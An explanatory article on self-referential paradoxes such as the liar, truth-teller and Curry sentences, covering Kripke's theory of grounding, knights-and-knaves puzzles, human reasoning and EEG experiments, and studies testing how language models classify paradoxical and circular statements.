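# How language models handle liar, Curry and other self-referential sentences

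## Liar, truth-teller and Curry sentences and how they differ

A self-referential sentence is a sentence about itself. Many are harmless, such as "This sentence has five words", which is true. Difficulties begin when a sentence is about its own truth. "This sentence is false", which philosophers call the liar, seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. The puzzle was well known in antiquity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Insolubles*, medieval logicians discussed it and dozens of variants at length from the late twelfth century onwards. It has been part of mathematical logic since the 1930s, when Alfred Tarski used it to show that certain languages cannot define their own notion of truth.

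Researchers now test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on such sentences. This is partly to see how well the models reason, and partly because any text a model generates about its own reliability is also about the truth of its own statements.

A liar sentence says that it is false, and a truth-teller sentence says that it is true, as in "This sentence is true." A Curry sentence, named after the logician Haskell Curry, says that if it is true, then something else is the case, as in "If this sentence is true, then Germany borders China."

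### Counting consistent assignments

If the liar sentence, "This sentence is false," is true, then what it says is correct, so it is false. If it is false, then what it says is again correct, so it is true. Anyone who also holds that every sentence is either true or false must conclude that the liar is both. In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, every sentence follows from such a contradiction.

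The same test gives a different result for the truth-teller, "This sentence is true." If it is true, then things are as it says. If it is false, then it wrongly describes itself as true, as expected of a false sentence. Neither supposition leads to a contradiction, but nothing determines whether the sentence is true or false.

A consistent assignment marks every statement in a set true or false so that each mark agrees with what the statement says. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026), a study of how language models handle statements about one another's truth, writes this condition as *x* = *F*(*x*), where *x* is the list of marks, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and *F* is the rule that works out from those marks what value each statement should have. For the liar, the equation is *x* = 1 − *x*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so there is no consistent assignment. For the truth-teller, it is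 *x* = *x*, which both values satisfy, so there are two.

Neither result requires a sentence to mention itself directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) describes a brother and sister, Max and Agnes. Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. If Max is right, then Agnes is right, so Max is wrong. If Max is wrong, then Agnes is right, so Max is right. A set of statements like this one, in which the truth of some statement depends on itself through a chain of references, is a circular system. The liar and the truth-teller are circular systems with one statement each.

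It would be natural to think that every circular system has either too few solutions or too many, but some have exactly one. Bae gives this example with three speakers:

- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

A's statement is equivalent to B's, so the two must have the same truth value. C says that their values differ, so C is false. B says that C is false, so B is true, and so is A. This is the only consistent assignment of truth values. Language models have difficulty with systems like this one, which look paradoxical but have an ordinary solution.

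The wording of a sentence does not always show whether it is paradoxical. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Saul Kripke (1975) imagined a man called Jones who says "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false." Ordinarily, one could check this by going through Nixon's assertions. But suppose that one of them is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", that the rest are evenly split between true and false, and that Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. Then Jones's remark is true if and only if it is false, and neither man has to be aware of this. Kripke concluded that ordinary statements about truth risk being paradoxical, and that examining their grammar or meaning cannot identify the paradoxical ones in advance.

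Curry sentences fit the same scheme, with the added complication of the word "if". Ordinary reasoning about "if" and "true" seems to prove the second half of the sentence, whatever it says, merely because the sentence exists. Medieval logicians already had a version of this paradox, "If this conditional is true then a man is an ass." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) stresses that the argument does not depend on negation. A Curry sentence can lack both "not" and "false", so a reader who relies on those words to spot a paradox will miss it.

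The number of consistent assignments here depends on what "if" means. Logic textbooks generally start with the material conditional, on which "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. On this reading, the sentence about Germany and China has no consistent assignment, just like the liar. If it is true, its first half is true and its second half is false, so it is false. If it is false, its first half is false, so it is true. Replacing China with France makes the second half true, which makes the whole conditional true regardless of its first half, so there is exactly one consistent assignment. Many philosophers doubt that the everyday "if" is the material conditional, and the Curry paradox is most troublesome for theories that give "if" some stronger meaning.

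### Settling truth values in rounds

One can evaluate a set of statements by trying every possible assignment of truth values, but people more often follow the references. To find out whether Agnes is right, they look at what she was talking about, and if that is also about whether someone told the truth, they look further. Kripke turned this habit into a mathematical theory.

He began with a learner who does not yet understand the word "true". The learner's one instruction is that he may call a sentence true exactly when he may assert it, and may deny that it is true exactly when he may deny it. He is willing to assert "Snow is white", so he can also assert "'Snow is white' is true." If he finds "Snow is white" in a newspaper, he can assert "Some sentence in this newspaper is true", and then call that sentence true as well. In this way he can apply "true" to more and more sentences that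 contain the word.

Propagation is the same process run mechanically. It starts with the value of every statement unknown. In each round it evaluates all the statements using the values from the round before, and it stops when a round changes nothing. For this it needs rules for compound statements some of whose parts are still unknown. Kripke mainly used a scheme that logicians call strong Kleene, after the American logician Stephen Kleene:

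| P | Q | not P | P and Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| unknown | true | unknown | unknown | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | unknown | false | unknown |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | unknown | true | false | unknown |
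| false | false | true | false | false |

In the table, a compound sentence gets a value as soon as its known parts are enough to fix it. One false part makes an "and" sentence false whatever the value of the other part, and one true part likewise makes an "or" sentence true. "Unknown" marks the absence of a truth value, and Kripke was surprised when people took him to mean a third truth value.

The whole theory depends on the fact that, under these rules, filling in an unknown never overturns a value already reached. Values can therefore only accumulate, so with a finite number of statements the process must stop. Kripke called a stopping place a fixed point because another round of evaluation changes nothing. Propagation that starts with every value unknown reaches the smallest fixed point.

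In another of Kripke's Watergate examples, two remarks refer to each other but still get truth values, because facts outside the circle settle them. John Dean, Nixon's former counsel, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each remark covers the other, so they form a circle. But suppose that Dean has also said one plainly true thing about Watergate, and that everything else Nixon has said about it is plainly false. The first round settles those plain statements. In the second round, Nixon's sweeping remark comes out false, because it claims that all of Dean's statements are false and one of them is already true. In the third round, Dean's sweeping remark comes out true, because all of Nixon's statements are now false.

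A statement is grounded if propagation settles its value, and otherwise ungrounded. Both Dean's and Nixon's remarks are grounded. The liar is ungrounded because its value is "not" applied to an unknown, which the table leaves unknown in every round. The truth-teller and all three statements in Bae's example are also ungrounded. Bae's statements have a unique solution, which exhaustive search finds, but propagation can't settle A before B, B before C, or C before both A and B, so the first round settles nothing and the process stops.

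Being ungrounded is thus a much weaker condition than being paradoxical, which Kripke defined separately. Propagation can start with some sentences already assigned truth values. If the truth-teller is assumed true at the start, each later round confirms the assumption, and the result is another fixed point, larger than the smallest. Assuming that it is false works equally well. Neither assumption works for the liar, because the first round reverses whichever value it is given. Kripke called a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point. By this definition the liar is paradoxical, while the truth-teller is ungrounded but not paradoxical, and the choice of a value for it is arbitrary. He also gave an ungrounded sentence, "Either this sentence or its negation is true," which is true in some fixed points and false in none, so the only truth value it can be given is true.

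Kripke's notion applies to individual sentences, whereas a consistent assignment of truth values has to cover a whole set. The set containing the liar and "Snow is white" has no consistent assignment, even though "Snow is white" is true. The question of whether several statements "can all be given truth values" may therefore have a different right answer from a question about one of them.

### The island of knights and knaves

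Much of the experimental work uses puzzles about speakers instead of sentences. The setting comes from the logician Raymond Smullyan's *What is the name of this book?*, which has a long series of puzzles set on an island with two kinds of people. Knights say only true things, and knaves say only false ones. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say.

On the island, the liar becomes "I am a knave". A knight cannot say it, because it would be false, and a knave cannot say it, because it would be true. The truth-teller becomes "I am a knight", which a knight can say truthfully and a knave can say as a lie, so a listener cannot use it to work out which one is speaking. A liar sentence printed on a page exists, so its status has to be explained, whereas on the island one can simply conclude that nobody ever says it. Smullyan uses this in a puzzle retold in Yablo (2015), *Knights,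 Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*. A stranger fails to catch A's answer to a question, B reports that A called himself a knave, and C calls B a liar. No islander can have said what B reports, so B is a knave and C is a knight. A could be either.

Most island puzzles have exactly one solution. In one from McGill University's *Knights and Knaves*, a page of Smullyan-style problems, A says "I am a knave but B isn't." A cannot be a knight, since a knight would not call himself a knave. So A is a knave and his statement is false. Since its first half is true, its second half must be false, so B is also a knave. The statement is not paradoxical, even though it contains the island's liar sentence, "I am a knave."

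The match between the two settings depends on the island's rule that everything a given speaker says has the same truth value. Away from the island, "I always tell the truth" is a claim about everything a person says. "Everything I say is false" is then simply false if the speaker has said anything true, and paradoxical only if everything else the speaker has said is false. Yablo is more interested in the case where a person whose other statements are all true adds "Everything I say is true". Most of us would want to agree, but the remark is also about itself, so Kripke's theory classes it as ungrounded, along with the truth-teller. Yablo considers this a problem for the theory because, however often the references lead back to the remark, there is always also a path to the facts through the speaker's other statements, whereas the truth-teller depends only on itself.

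### What philosophers say about the liar

Checking the two cases, true and false, shows that the liar sentence has no consistent truth value, but philosophers still disagree about what to conclude from this.

John Buridan, who taught in Paris in the fourteenth century, held that the liar sentence is false. On his mature view, every proposition implies a second proposition, which says that the first is true. Since the liar cannot be true, the proposition it implies is false, and this makes the liar false too. Buridan therefore rejected the inference from "things are as it says" to "it is true". Thomas Bradwardine had reached the same conclusion at Oxford in the 1320s by a related argument. Almost all medieval authors kept the principle that every proposition is true or false.

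Many modern philosophers say that the liar sentence is neither true nor false, and they usually make this precise with Kripke's construction, in which the sentence never receives a truth value. Graham Priest argues that it is both true and false. He accepts the contradiction and rejects the rule that a contradiction implies every statement. Tarski prevents the sentence from being formed by requiring that truth for one language be defined in a second, richer language, so the word "false" in a sentence can never apply to that same sentence. Kripke objected that English seems to have just one word "true", not an endless series of them.

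The second verdict, "neither", has a well-known problem with the sentence "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true. But that is what it says, so it is true. Defenders of the verdict have replies, but these tend to introduce new notions from which one can build a new liar, a pattern philosophers call revenge. Kripke's learner runs into a version of the problem, since he never calls the liar true but his instructions do not allow him to say that it is not true. Kripke declined to present his theory as the solution. Critics of the verdict "both" doubt that its defenders can explain what it is for a sentence to be true and not also false.

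No single verdict on the liar can be marked as the correct one. Buridan called it false, and the views that it is neither true nor false, or both, have equally respectable support. An experimenter can still set a question with a right answer by defining the options. Bae, for instance, tells the models to answer INCONSISTENT if no assignment satisfies all the conditions at once. Under that rule, INCONSISTENT is correct for the liar and wrong for the truth-teller, whichever philosophical view one holds.

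### What a language model does with a sentence

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers (its weights) come from training on text. Its basic task is to predict how a text continues. The input text, or prompt, is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes every token's list, taking the preceding tokens into account. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

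A language model can reach a verdict on a sentence in two ways. If it has to answer "true" or "false" immediately, any evaluation must happen in the pass through its layers that produces the answer. Alternatively, it can first write a reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards its answer. Each new token then depends on the trace so far, so the model can try one assignment of truth values in writing, find that it fails and try the next. The trace may not accurately describe the calculation that led to the verdict.

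Reading a model's activations requires its weights, so research on what happens inside models relies heavily on open models, whose weights researchers can download. Bae used four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each model received a circular system with the answer rules, then wrote brief reasoning and a final line with its verdict. Bae also recorded the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer.

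## How people judge liar and truth-teller sentences

People's verdicts on liar and truth-teller sentences seem to depend on whether they answer immediately or work through the sentence first, as language models can also do. People tend to call the liar "false" when they answer quickly and "neither true nor false" when they think about it longer. Many accept the truth-teller as true. These findings come from only a few experiments, and most of the participants were students or people who signed up online.

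### The collapse illusion

Knights-and-knaves puzzles became a laboratory task in 1989, when the psychologist Lance Rips used puzzles modelled on Smullyan's to study how people reason. Psychologists using the task generally treated some answers as errors. Elqayam (2005), in *Mental Models, Model-theoretic Semantics, and the Psychosemantic Conception of Truth*, objected that nobody can identify errors without first choosing a theory of truth, because different theories support different answers. She also noted that experiments on words like "and", "or" and "if" had nearly always joined statements that were plainly true or plainly false. In her own experiments, one of the joined statements was a liar or a truth-teller.

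Under the strong Kleene rules, "I am a knave and snow is white" and "I am a knight and snow is white" are both unknown, since each joins an unknown to a truth. People tend not to call the first true or false, but they normally call the second true, often as readily as "The sky is blue and snow is white". Elqayam named this the collapse illusion. In many-valued logic, collapsing a truth table means reducing its number of truth values, and here people treat a table with three values as if it had only true and false.

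Elqayam had predicted the difference from Kripke's theory. A person can consistently give the truth-teller a truth value and then treat it like an ordinary sentence. This should be harder to do with the liar, because neither truth value is consistent for it.

She gave each student two scores, strength and collapse. Strength is the share of sentences with a liar or truth-teller part that the student judged true or false. It averaged 0.23 for liar parts and 0.50 for truth-teller parts. Collapse is the share of these sentences that the student judged the same way as the matching sentence with an ordinary part. It averaged 0.63 for liar parts and 0.74 for truth-teller parts.

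Both differences were statistically significant, but the scores themselves are hard to reconcile. Students presumably called most of the ordinary sentences true or false, so a sentence could hardly count as collapsed unless they called it true or false too. The collapse scores should therefore be no higher than the strength scores, but they are much higher. It seems safer to rely on the direction of the difference, which Elqayam found in three experiments with different groups of students and different methods.

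In two experiments published the following year, people again tended to judge "I am telling the truth" true and "I am lying" neither true nor false. In the second experiment, shallow reasoners were more prone to the illusion.

One proposed explanation is that people consider a single possibility at a time and keep it unless they find a reason to reject it. Psychologists call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough. Someone who reads "I am telling the truth" supposes that it is true, finds no contradiction and stops. To discover that the sentence has no settled value, they would also have to suppose that it is false and notice that this works equally well. With "I am lying", both suppositions lead to a contradiction, so people answer "neither".

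This explanation works only if people start by supposing a sentence true, because someone who started by supposing the truth-teller false would find no contradiction either. Elqayam takes this assumption from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models. According to this theory, people reason by imagining situations that fit what they have read, and to save effort they first imagine only those in which it is true.

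Experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in the early 1990s also suggest that people take sentences to be true by default. *Psychophysiological approach to the Liar paradox* (Rudnicki and Łukowski, 2019) describes how participants read sentences whose colour marked them as true or false, and some participants had to count backwards in their heads as they read. Those who counted later remembered some false sentences as true, but almost never remembered true ones as false. However, remembering whether a sentence was marked true or false is a different task from judging a sentence that refers to itself.

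"Illusion" may be a slightly strong word for calling the truth-teller true, since doing so contradicts nothing. The mistake is to think that its truth value is settled. If an experimenter asks whether the truth-teller *can* be true, the right answer is "yes".

Elqayam also argued against Rips's theory of reasoning, which holds that people solve these puzzles with formal rules of inference that need no concept of truth. In Elqayam's view, if Rips were right, people would treat all sentences without a truth value alike, and they don't. That prediction doesn't seem to follow from the theory, because a person who follows formal rules can also suppose that a sentence is true and look for a contradiction. They would find one for the liar but not for the truth-teller.

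### Quick and reflective answers

The same procedure can also lead a person to judge the liar false if they stop halfway. They suppose that "This sentence is false" is true, see that it would then be false, and conclude that it is false. They would have to continue to see that if the sentence is false, it is also true.

This would fit the results of an experiment by the philosophers Robert Barnard, Joseph Ulatowski and Jonathan Weinberg, who recruited 236 people online, partly through the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Wang's *Reflections on the Liar*, a review of the 2017 book that contains the study, reports that quick, associative judgements of the liar were mostly "false", while more reflective ones were generally "neither true nor false", especially among people with some philosophical training. Answers also varied with people's acceptance of certain logical principles, their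 gender, their religious belief, and whether they faced the liar as a theoretical or a practical problem. The three philosophers regard these findings as preliminary.

They nevertheless argue that if greater reflection or expertise makes people more likely to answer "neither", this is "legitimately some reason" to think that "neither" is correct. In many areas this inference would be sensible. For example, if people who checked a long sum more carefully tended to reach the same total, it would be reasonable to trust that total.

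Wang is unconvinced and says the result will not persuade philosophers who already reject "neither". The effect of training is also hard to interpret. Many philosophy students learn about the liar in class, where "neither" is one of the standard answers, and some may be repeating what they were taught. People who accept "neither" can also abandon it on further reflection, once they notice the revenge problem.

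The contrast between quick and reflective answers comes from dual-process theories, which divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. In the simplest version, intuition supplies a wrong answer and deliberation sometimes corrects it. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) suggests that this account is too simple to explain a related error. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although Noah took them. Based on three experiments, the paper proposes that people can have both correct and incorrect intuitions about such a question, and that their answer depends on how the two interact.

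A reader of the liar sentence might similarly be inclined to say "false" while sensing that something is wrong. Comparing more and less reflective people cannot show whether this happens, or whether any one person moves from "false" to "neither". Asking each person twice, first under time pressure and then with time to think, would be more informative.

The available answers also affect what an experiment can show. A person may choose "neither" because they believe the sentence lacks a truth value, as many philosophers do, or merely because they tried both values and found neither consistent. "Both" is even harder to interpret, because it can mean that the sentence is true and false at once, which is Priest's view of the liar, or that either value would be consistent, which is the correct description of the truth-teller.

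The wording may matter too. Some participants judged "I am lying" and others judged "This sentence is false", which are not quite equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the liar opens by claiming that its own first sentence is a lie. To derive the contradiction, the article must also assume that people normally say things in order to be believed, and that saying something untrue with that intention is lying. A participant who doubts these assumptions can call "I am lying" false without contradicting themselves.

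There is no single human answer to compare with a language model's. A model that calls the liar sentence false gives the same verdict as many people who answer quickly, and one that calls the truth-teller sentence true makes a common human mistake.

### Brain responses to the last word

Rudnicki and Łukowski studied how people interpret the liar sentence before they have had time to reason about it. They were testing Buridan's idea that every sentence implies its own truth. If readers understand sentences this way, they should treat the liar as an ordinary false sentence.

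They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Averaging the recordings over many sentences of the same kind removes most of the unrelated activity and leaves the brain's typical response to a word. One part of this response, the N400, is a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears and is larger when the word does not fit what the reader expected. In an experiment by Peter Hagoort and colleagues, described in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, the false sentence "Dutch trains are white and very crowded" produced a larger N400 than the true version, which has "yellow" instead of "white". The nonsensical "Dutch trains are sour and very crowded" produced the largest.

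Thirty students in Warsaw silently read 267 Polish sentences, which appeared on a screen one word at a time. Besides liars and truth-tellers, they read true, false and nonsensical sentences, some self-referential and some about the world. Each of these eight kinds had 35 sentences, except the truth-tellers, which had only 22 because Polish has so few synonyms for "truth". The researchers included the other self-referential sentences to check that any unusual response to the liar was not merely a response to self-reference. To keep the students from paying special attention to the paradoxes, the researchers told them beforehand only that the study was about natural language.

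Rudnicki and Łukowski measured the average voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the last word. They left the nonsensical sentences out of this comparison because the response to them had a very different time course.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Average voltage (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | "This statement is false" | −0.63 |
| False, about itself | "This sentence is in German" | −0.63 |
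| False, about the world | "Sun is a planet" | −0.52 |
| Truth-teller | "This statement is true" | −0.30 |
| True, about the world | "Sun is a star" | −0.17 |
| True, about itself | a sentence that correctly names its own language | −0.16 |

Liar sentences produced a significantly larger N400 than true self-referential sentences (p = 0.008), and their average N400 matched that of the false ones to two decimal places (p = 0.98). Truth-teller sentences differed significantly from the false sentences (p = 0.042) but not from the true ones (p = 0.38). Rudnicki and Łukowski concluded that the brain processes the liar "identically to false sentences" and the truth-teller in the same way as true ones.

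These tests are not enough to justify the word "identically". A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. A high p-value means that the data do not rule out "no difference", but they may not rule out a sizeable difference either. On average, the response to truth-tellers was 0.14 microvolts more negative than the response to true sentences. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences compatible with the data, from 0.46 microvolts more negative to 0.18 less negative. The gap between true and false self-referential sentences was 0.47 microvolts, so the response to truth-tellers may have been the same as for true sentences or much of the way towards that for false ones.

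Responses to liar sentences and false sentences match more closely, but the uncertainty is probably similar to that of the other comparisons, where the margins of error that can be calculated are about a third of a microvolt either way. To show that two responses are practically the same, researchers usually decide in advance the largest difference they will ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. This would have been difficult with the 30 people in this study.

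The study's appendix also reports that the negative voltage seemed to begin earlier for liar sentences (about 100 milliseconds after the last word) than for false ones (about 190 milliseconds). The researchers judged this by eye from averaged curves, without a statistical test, but it does not fit well with the idea that people process both kinds of sentence in the same way.

### What the N400 says about the liar

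Even if the liar does produce the same N400 as a false sentence, that would not show that readers understand it as false. Rudnicki and Łukowski acknowledge that the N400 reflects a mismatch with expectations, which can have causes other than falsity. But they argue that 400 milliseconds is too early for conscious reasoning, so the response cannot come from noticing the paradox. At this stage, they say, only an unknown or unexpected word requires extra effort. Since everyone knows the word "false", they conclude that readers must have been expecting "true", as Buridan's principle would predict.

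The last step is the weak point, because readers might expect "true" for reasons unrelated to Buridan. It may just be the more familiar ending for a sentence that begins "This statement is". Every liar sentence ended in a word for "false" and every truth-teller in a word for "true", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the word from that of the paradox. A better comparison would include true sentences that end in "false", such as "The claim that the sun is a planet is false." If these also produced a large N400, the word would be enough to explain the result.

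*Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* also describes an older experiment by Ira Fischler and colleagues, in which the N400 depended on how the words were related, not on whether the sentence was true. The false sentence "A bee is a truck" produced a larger N400 than the true sentence "A bee is an insect", but the true sentence "A bee is not a truck" also produced a larger N400 than the false sentence "A bee is not an insect".

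The brain's response to a false statement can also depend on who makes it. In *Yes, You Can?*, false statements of general knowledge produced an N400, a brain response, whoever made them. False political statements produced a similar response when they came from a government minister, but not when they came from a speaker the participants could not identify.

*Dogs Cannot Bark*, a study of negated statements, did find a larger N400 (a negative voltage, measured here between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a word) for words that made a statement false than for words that made it true. So the truth of a sentence can sometimes affect the response, perhaps because it helps readers to predict the next word. But an N400 by itself does not show that a reader has taken a sentence to be false.

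Even if readers did expect "true" because they take statements to be true by default, that would not establish Buridan's principle, which is about what sentences imply. Rudnicki and Łukowski say they have not shown the liar to be false. They think their result matters mainly for theories of truth that try to describe how people understand language.

After the recording, the students gave their opinion of "This sentence is false". Eighteen said it was false, five said it was true and seven said it was neither. A majority agreed with Buridan, as did most of the people who answered quickly in the American study. But with only 30 students, the share answering "false" in a larger, similar group could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The students had also read 35 liar sentences by then, so their answers were not first impressions.

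The researchers found no sign that the students' brain responses depended on these opinions (p = 0.46). If the N400 reflected a judgement that the sentence is false, one might expect it to be weaker in the twelve students who did not give that answer. The comparison is weak, since only five students said "true" and seven said "neither". These students could also have taken the sentence as false at first and changed their minds later.

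The early response and the later answer can differ because they occur at different stages of reading. A reader may be surprised by the word "false" within half a second, then decide that the sentence is false, and after more thought settle on "neither". Two people who reach different verdicts can therefore have the same N400.

Nine of the students had heard of the liar paradox before the experiment, and their N400 to liar sentences tended to be smaller than the other students'. The difference was not significant (p = 0.14), but it appeared only for the liar sentences. Familiarity would explain it, since people who already know the sentence have less reason to be surprised by its ending.

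## How well models recognise self-reference and paradox

To judge "This sentence is false", a reader has to recognise that "this sentence" refers to the sentence itself, then decide what kind of sentence it is. A model could manage the first step and still mistake the liar sentence for an ordinary falsehood. It could also answer "paradox" because the sentence is famous, without following the reference. The main test of recognising self-reference dates from January 2024, and the most careful tests of classifying such sentences used small open models, so none of them shows how the strongest current models would do.

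### Following "this sentence"

Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *I am a Strange Dataset*, tested whether models recognise self-reference, using 200 pairs of statements. The statements in each pair begin alike but have different endings, which make one true and the other false. One pair begins "The penultimate word in this sentence is". The true ending is "is", because adding a word makes "is" the second-to-last word. The false ending is "sentence", the second-to-last word before the ending is added. In every pair, the false ending would be true if "this sentence" meant only the opening words. The rules for writing the pairs required each statement to be either true or false, which excludes liar sentences.

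In the generation task, the researchers gave a model only the opening words and checked which ending it gave the higher probability. In the verification task, the model read each finished statement and judged it true or false. Each statement in a pair counted for half a point, so a model that always answered "true" would score 50%, the same as guessing. Because some models favour one answer whatever they read, the researchers added a relative score, which only required a model to favour "true" more for the true statement than for the false one.

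| Task | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 70B (base version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | not tested | not tested | not tested | 57% |
| Verification, no examples in the prompt | not tested | 59.25% | 53% | 53.25% |
| Verification, with examples | 89.25% | 60.25% | 53% | 55.25% |
| Relative score, with examples | 93% | 66% | 61% | 57.5% |
| Verification after written reasoning | not tested | 66% | 51% | 2.5% |

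GPT-4 was the only model that scored significantly above chance on every measure the researchers could apply to it. On the generation task, the open models scored between 52.5% and 57%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Llama's 2.5% is mostly due to its failure to answer in the required form, since the scoring program gave credit only if the model's text contained the correct word ("true" or "false") and not the other.

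The human participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a short qualifying test. Up to ten of them judged each statement, and the researchers scored their combined votes. One person working alone would probably score somewhat below 89%, but still above GPT-4.

A second experiment suggests that self-reference was not the models' main difficulty. For 95 of the pairs, Thrush and colleagues wrote control versions that replaced "this sentence" with "the following sentence" and then gave the original statement. Each claim was now about a different sentence, so judging it took the same counting and grammar but no self-reference. Most models still scored close to chance. In one item, almost every word appears twice in a row, and the sentence claims that all its words are repeated. GPT-4 judged the claim true, although the last two words appear only once, and it made the same mistake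 in the control version.

Self-reference itself may have made the task harder for GPT-4. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 12 points higher on the controls than on the self-referential sentences, with a margin of error of 7. Its other four comparisons also favoured the controls, but those differences could have arisen by chance. Such comparisons reveal little unless a model is fairly good at the controls, and in January 2024 none was.

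Some of GPT-4's correct answers were also lucky. One statement says that the digit 1 appears in it "exactly 1 plus one times", which is true, because the digit appears twice. GPT-4 answered "true", but it reached two by counting one digit and the word "one".

These scores are old, but nobody seems to have published newer ones. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, a paper from February 2026, still cites the 2024 result when it discusses this ability. *Speaking of Language*, an April 2026 survey of research on how models handle language about language, lists their understanding of self-referential sentences as an open question. Models that write a long reasoning trace can check a sentence word by word, so they would probably do much better than GPT-4 did.

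One small piece of newer evidence points that way. Besides the puzzles about named speakers, Bae gave four open models 64 items in ordinary English. Some referred to themselves but were still grounded. An example would be "This sentence is false and snow is green", which is false whatever the value of its first half because its second half is false. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, answered all the grounded items correctly and correctly labelled every liar item INCONSISTENT. However, the items were easier in one respect, since they didn't require counting words or letters, which the models of 2024 had difficulty with.

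### Sorting paradoxes from other puzzles

A model that follows a sentence's reference still has to classify the sentence. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) studied this with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with about four billion weights. Lee wrote five statements for each of 17 well-known cases from logic, philosophy and linguistics: a standard version, three rewordings and a coherent control on the same topic. The model had to label each of the 85 statements "coherent", "contradiction", "paradox" or "underdetermined".

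In this scheme, a contradiction states conditions that cannot hold together, such as that an object is entirely red and also not red. A paradox is an apparent contradiction that comes from self-reference, circularity, infinity or a system of rules. "Underdetermined" is for open conceptual questions, such as whether a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced all its planks. (Bae uses the word differently, for a statement that is true in some consistent assignments and false in others.)

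| Correct label | Number of statements | Number the model called paradoxes |
|---|---|---|
| Paradox | 32 | 31 |
| Contradiction | 24 | 12 |
| Coherent | 17 | 8 |
| Underdetermined | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 85 | 58 |

The model missed only one paradox, but it also labelled about half of the other items "paradox", so 31 of its 58 "paradox" answers were correct. Its accuracy across all four labels was 55%.

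Calling a contradiction a paradox is perhaps the mildest of these errors. In everyday English, "paradox" can mean almost any claim that seems to conflict with itself. AI researchers also use the word inconsistently. Bae notes that an older test called LogicNLI uses the label "Paradox" when both a statement and its negation follow from the premises. Lee would call this a contradiction. Lee suggests that the model may have learned to use "paradox" as a general response to puzzling claims. Alternatively, it may have a single internal signal for statements that are hard to interpret coherently.

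The errors on the eight coherent controls are harder to excuse, although some of Lee's labels are open to dispute. The control for the liar is "The previous sentence is false", which is odd when there is no obvious previous sentence. Lee also counts as a paradox the statement about a barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. If the barber is a villager, he shaves himself exactly when he doesn't. But the statement never says that he lives in the village, and if he doesn't, such a barber could exist. Lee acknowledges that drawing the categories differently would change the accuracy figure.

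The model also had to give its verdict before any written reasoning, because Lee asked for the label first and a one-sentence explanation afterwards. The verdict is therefore closer to a person's quick answer than to a reflective one. A model that could first work through in writing what follows if a statement is true, and what follows if it is false, might reject fewer of the coherent statements, but Lee's experiment cannot settle this.

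The 32 paradoxes also consist of only eight cases, each in four versions, so a model that had learned those eight from its training text could get nearly all of them right.

### Why a test needs more than paradoxes

Gemma scored 97% on Lee's 32 paradoxes, but a program that always answered "paradox" would have scored 100%. On all 85 statements, that program would have scored 38%, well below Gemma's 55%. Gemma therefore did better than it would have by repeating one word, but this is clear only when the other 53 statements are included.

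Adding a few ordinary statements is not enough if they remain a small minority. Lee also merged the labels into two, coherent and not coherent, which raised the model's accuracy to 82%. But 80% of the statements were not coherent, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 80%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two groups, avoids this problem. The model's balanced accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for a program that always gives the same answer.

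Bae's experiment shows the same problem in larger circular systems. On average, the four models correctly answered INCONSISTENT 64% of the time for systems with no consistent assignment, but they also gave that answer 43% of the time for circular systems that do have one. The difference of 21 percentage points is a better measure of how well the models could tell the systems apart than the 64% alone.

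Another precaution is to ask for an explanation, as Bin Chen and colleagues do in *ParaSuite*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. According to Bae, it tests whether models can identify and explain the contradiction in a paradox. The program that only prints "paradox" would fail such a test, but a model could still pass by repeating a textbook explanation. A model that explains real paradoxes well could also report paradoxes where there are none. *ParaSuite* is also meant to improve models' reasoning, as its subtitle, *Boosting LLM reasoning via paradox resolution*, indicates. Better performance on paradoxes would be more convincing evidence of improved reasoning if false alarms on coherent statements did not also increase.

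### Recall and reasoning

Another disadvantage of using famous paradoxes as test questions is that a model can answer from memory. The liar appears in many books, articles and online discussions, so a model can learn that the word "paradox" usually follows it. A correct answer therefore does not necessarily show that the model can work out whether a sentence is paradoxical.

Rewording the question while keeping its logic helps to detect whether a model has only learned to associate certain words with "paradox". If it has, its accuracy should fall as those words disappear, whereas a model that has worked out why the liar has no consistent truth value should do about as well as before.

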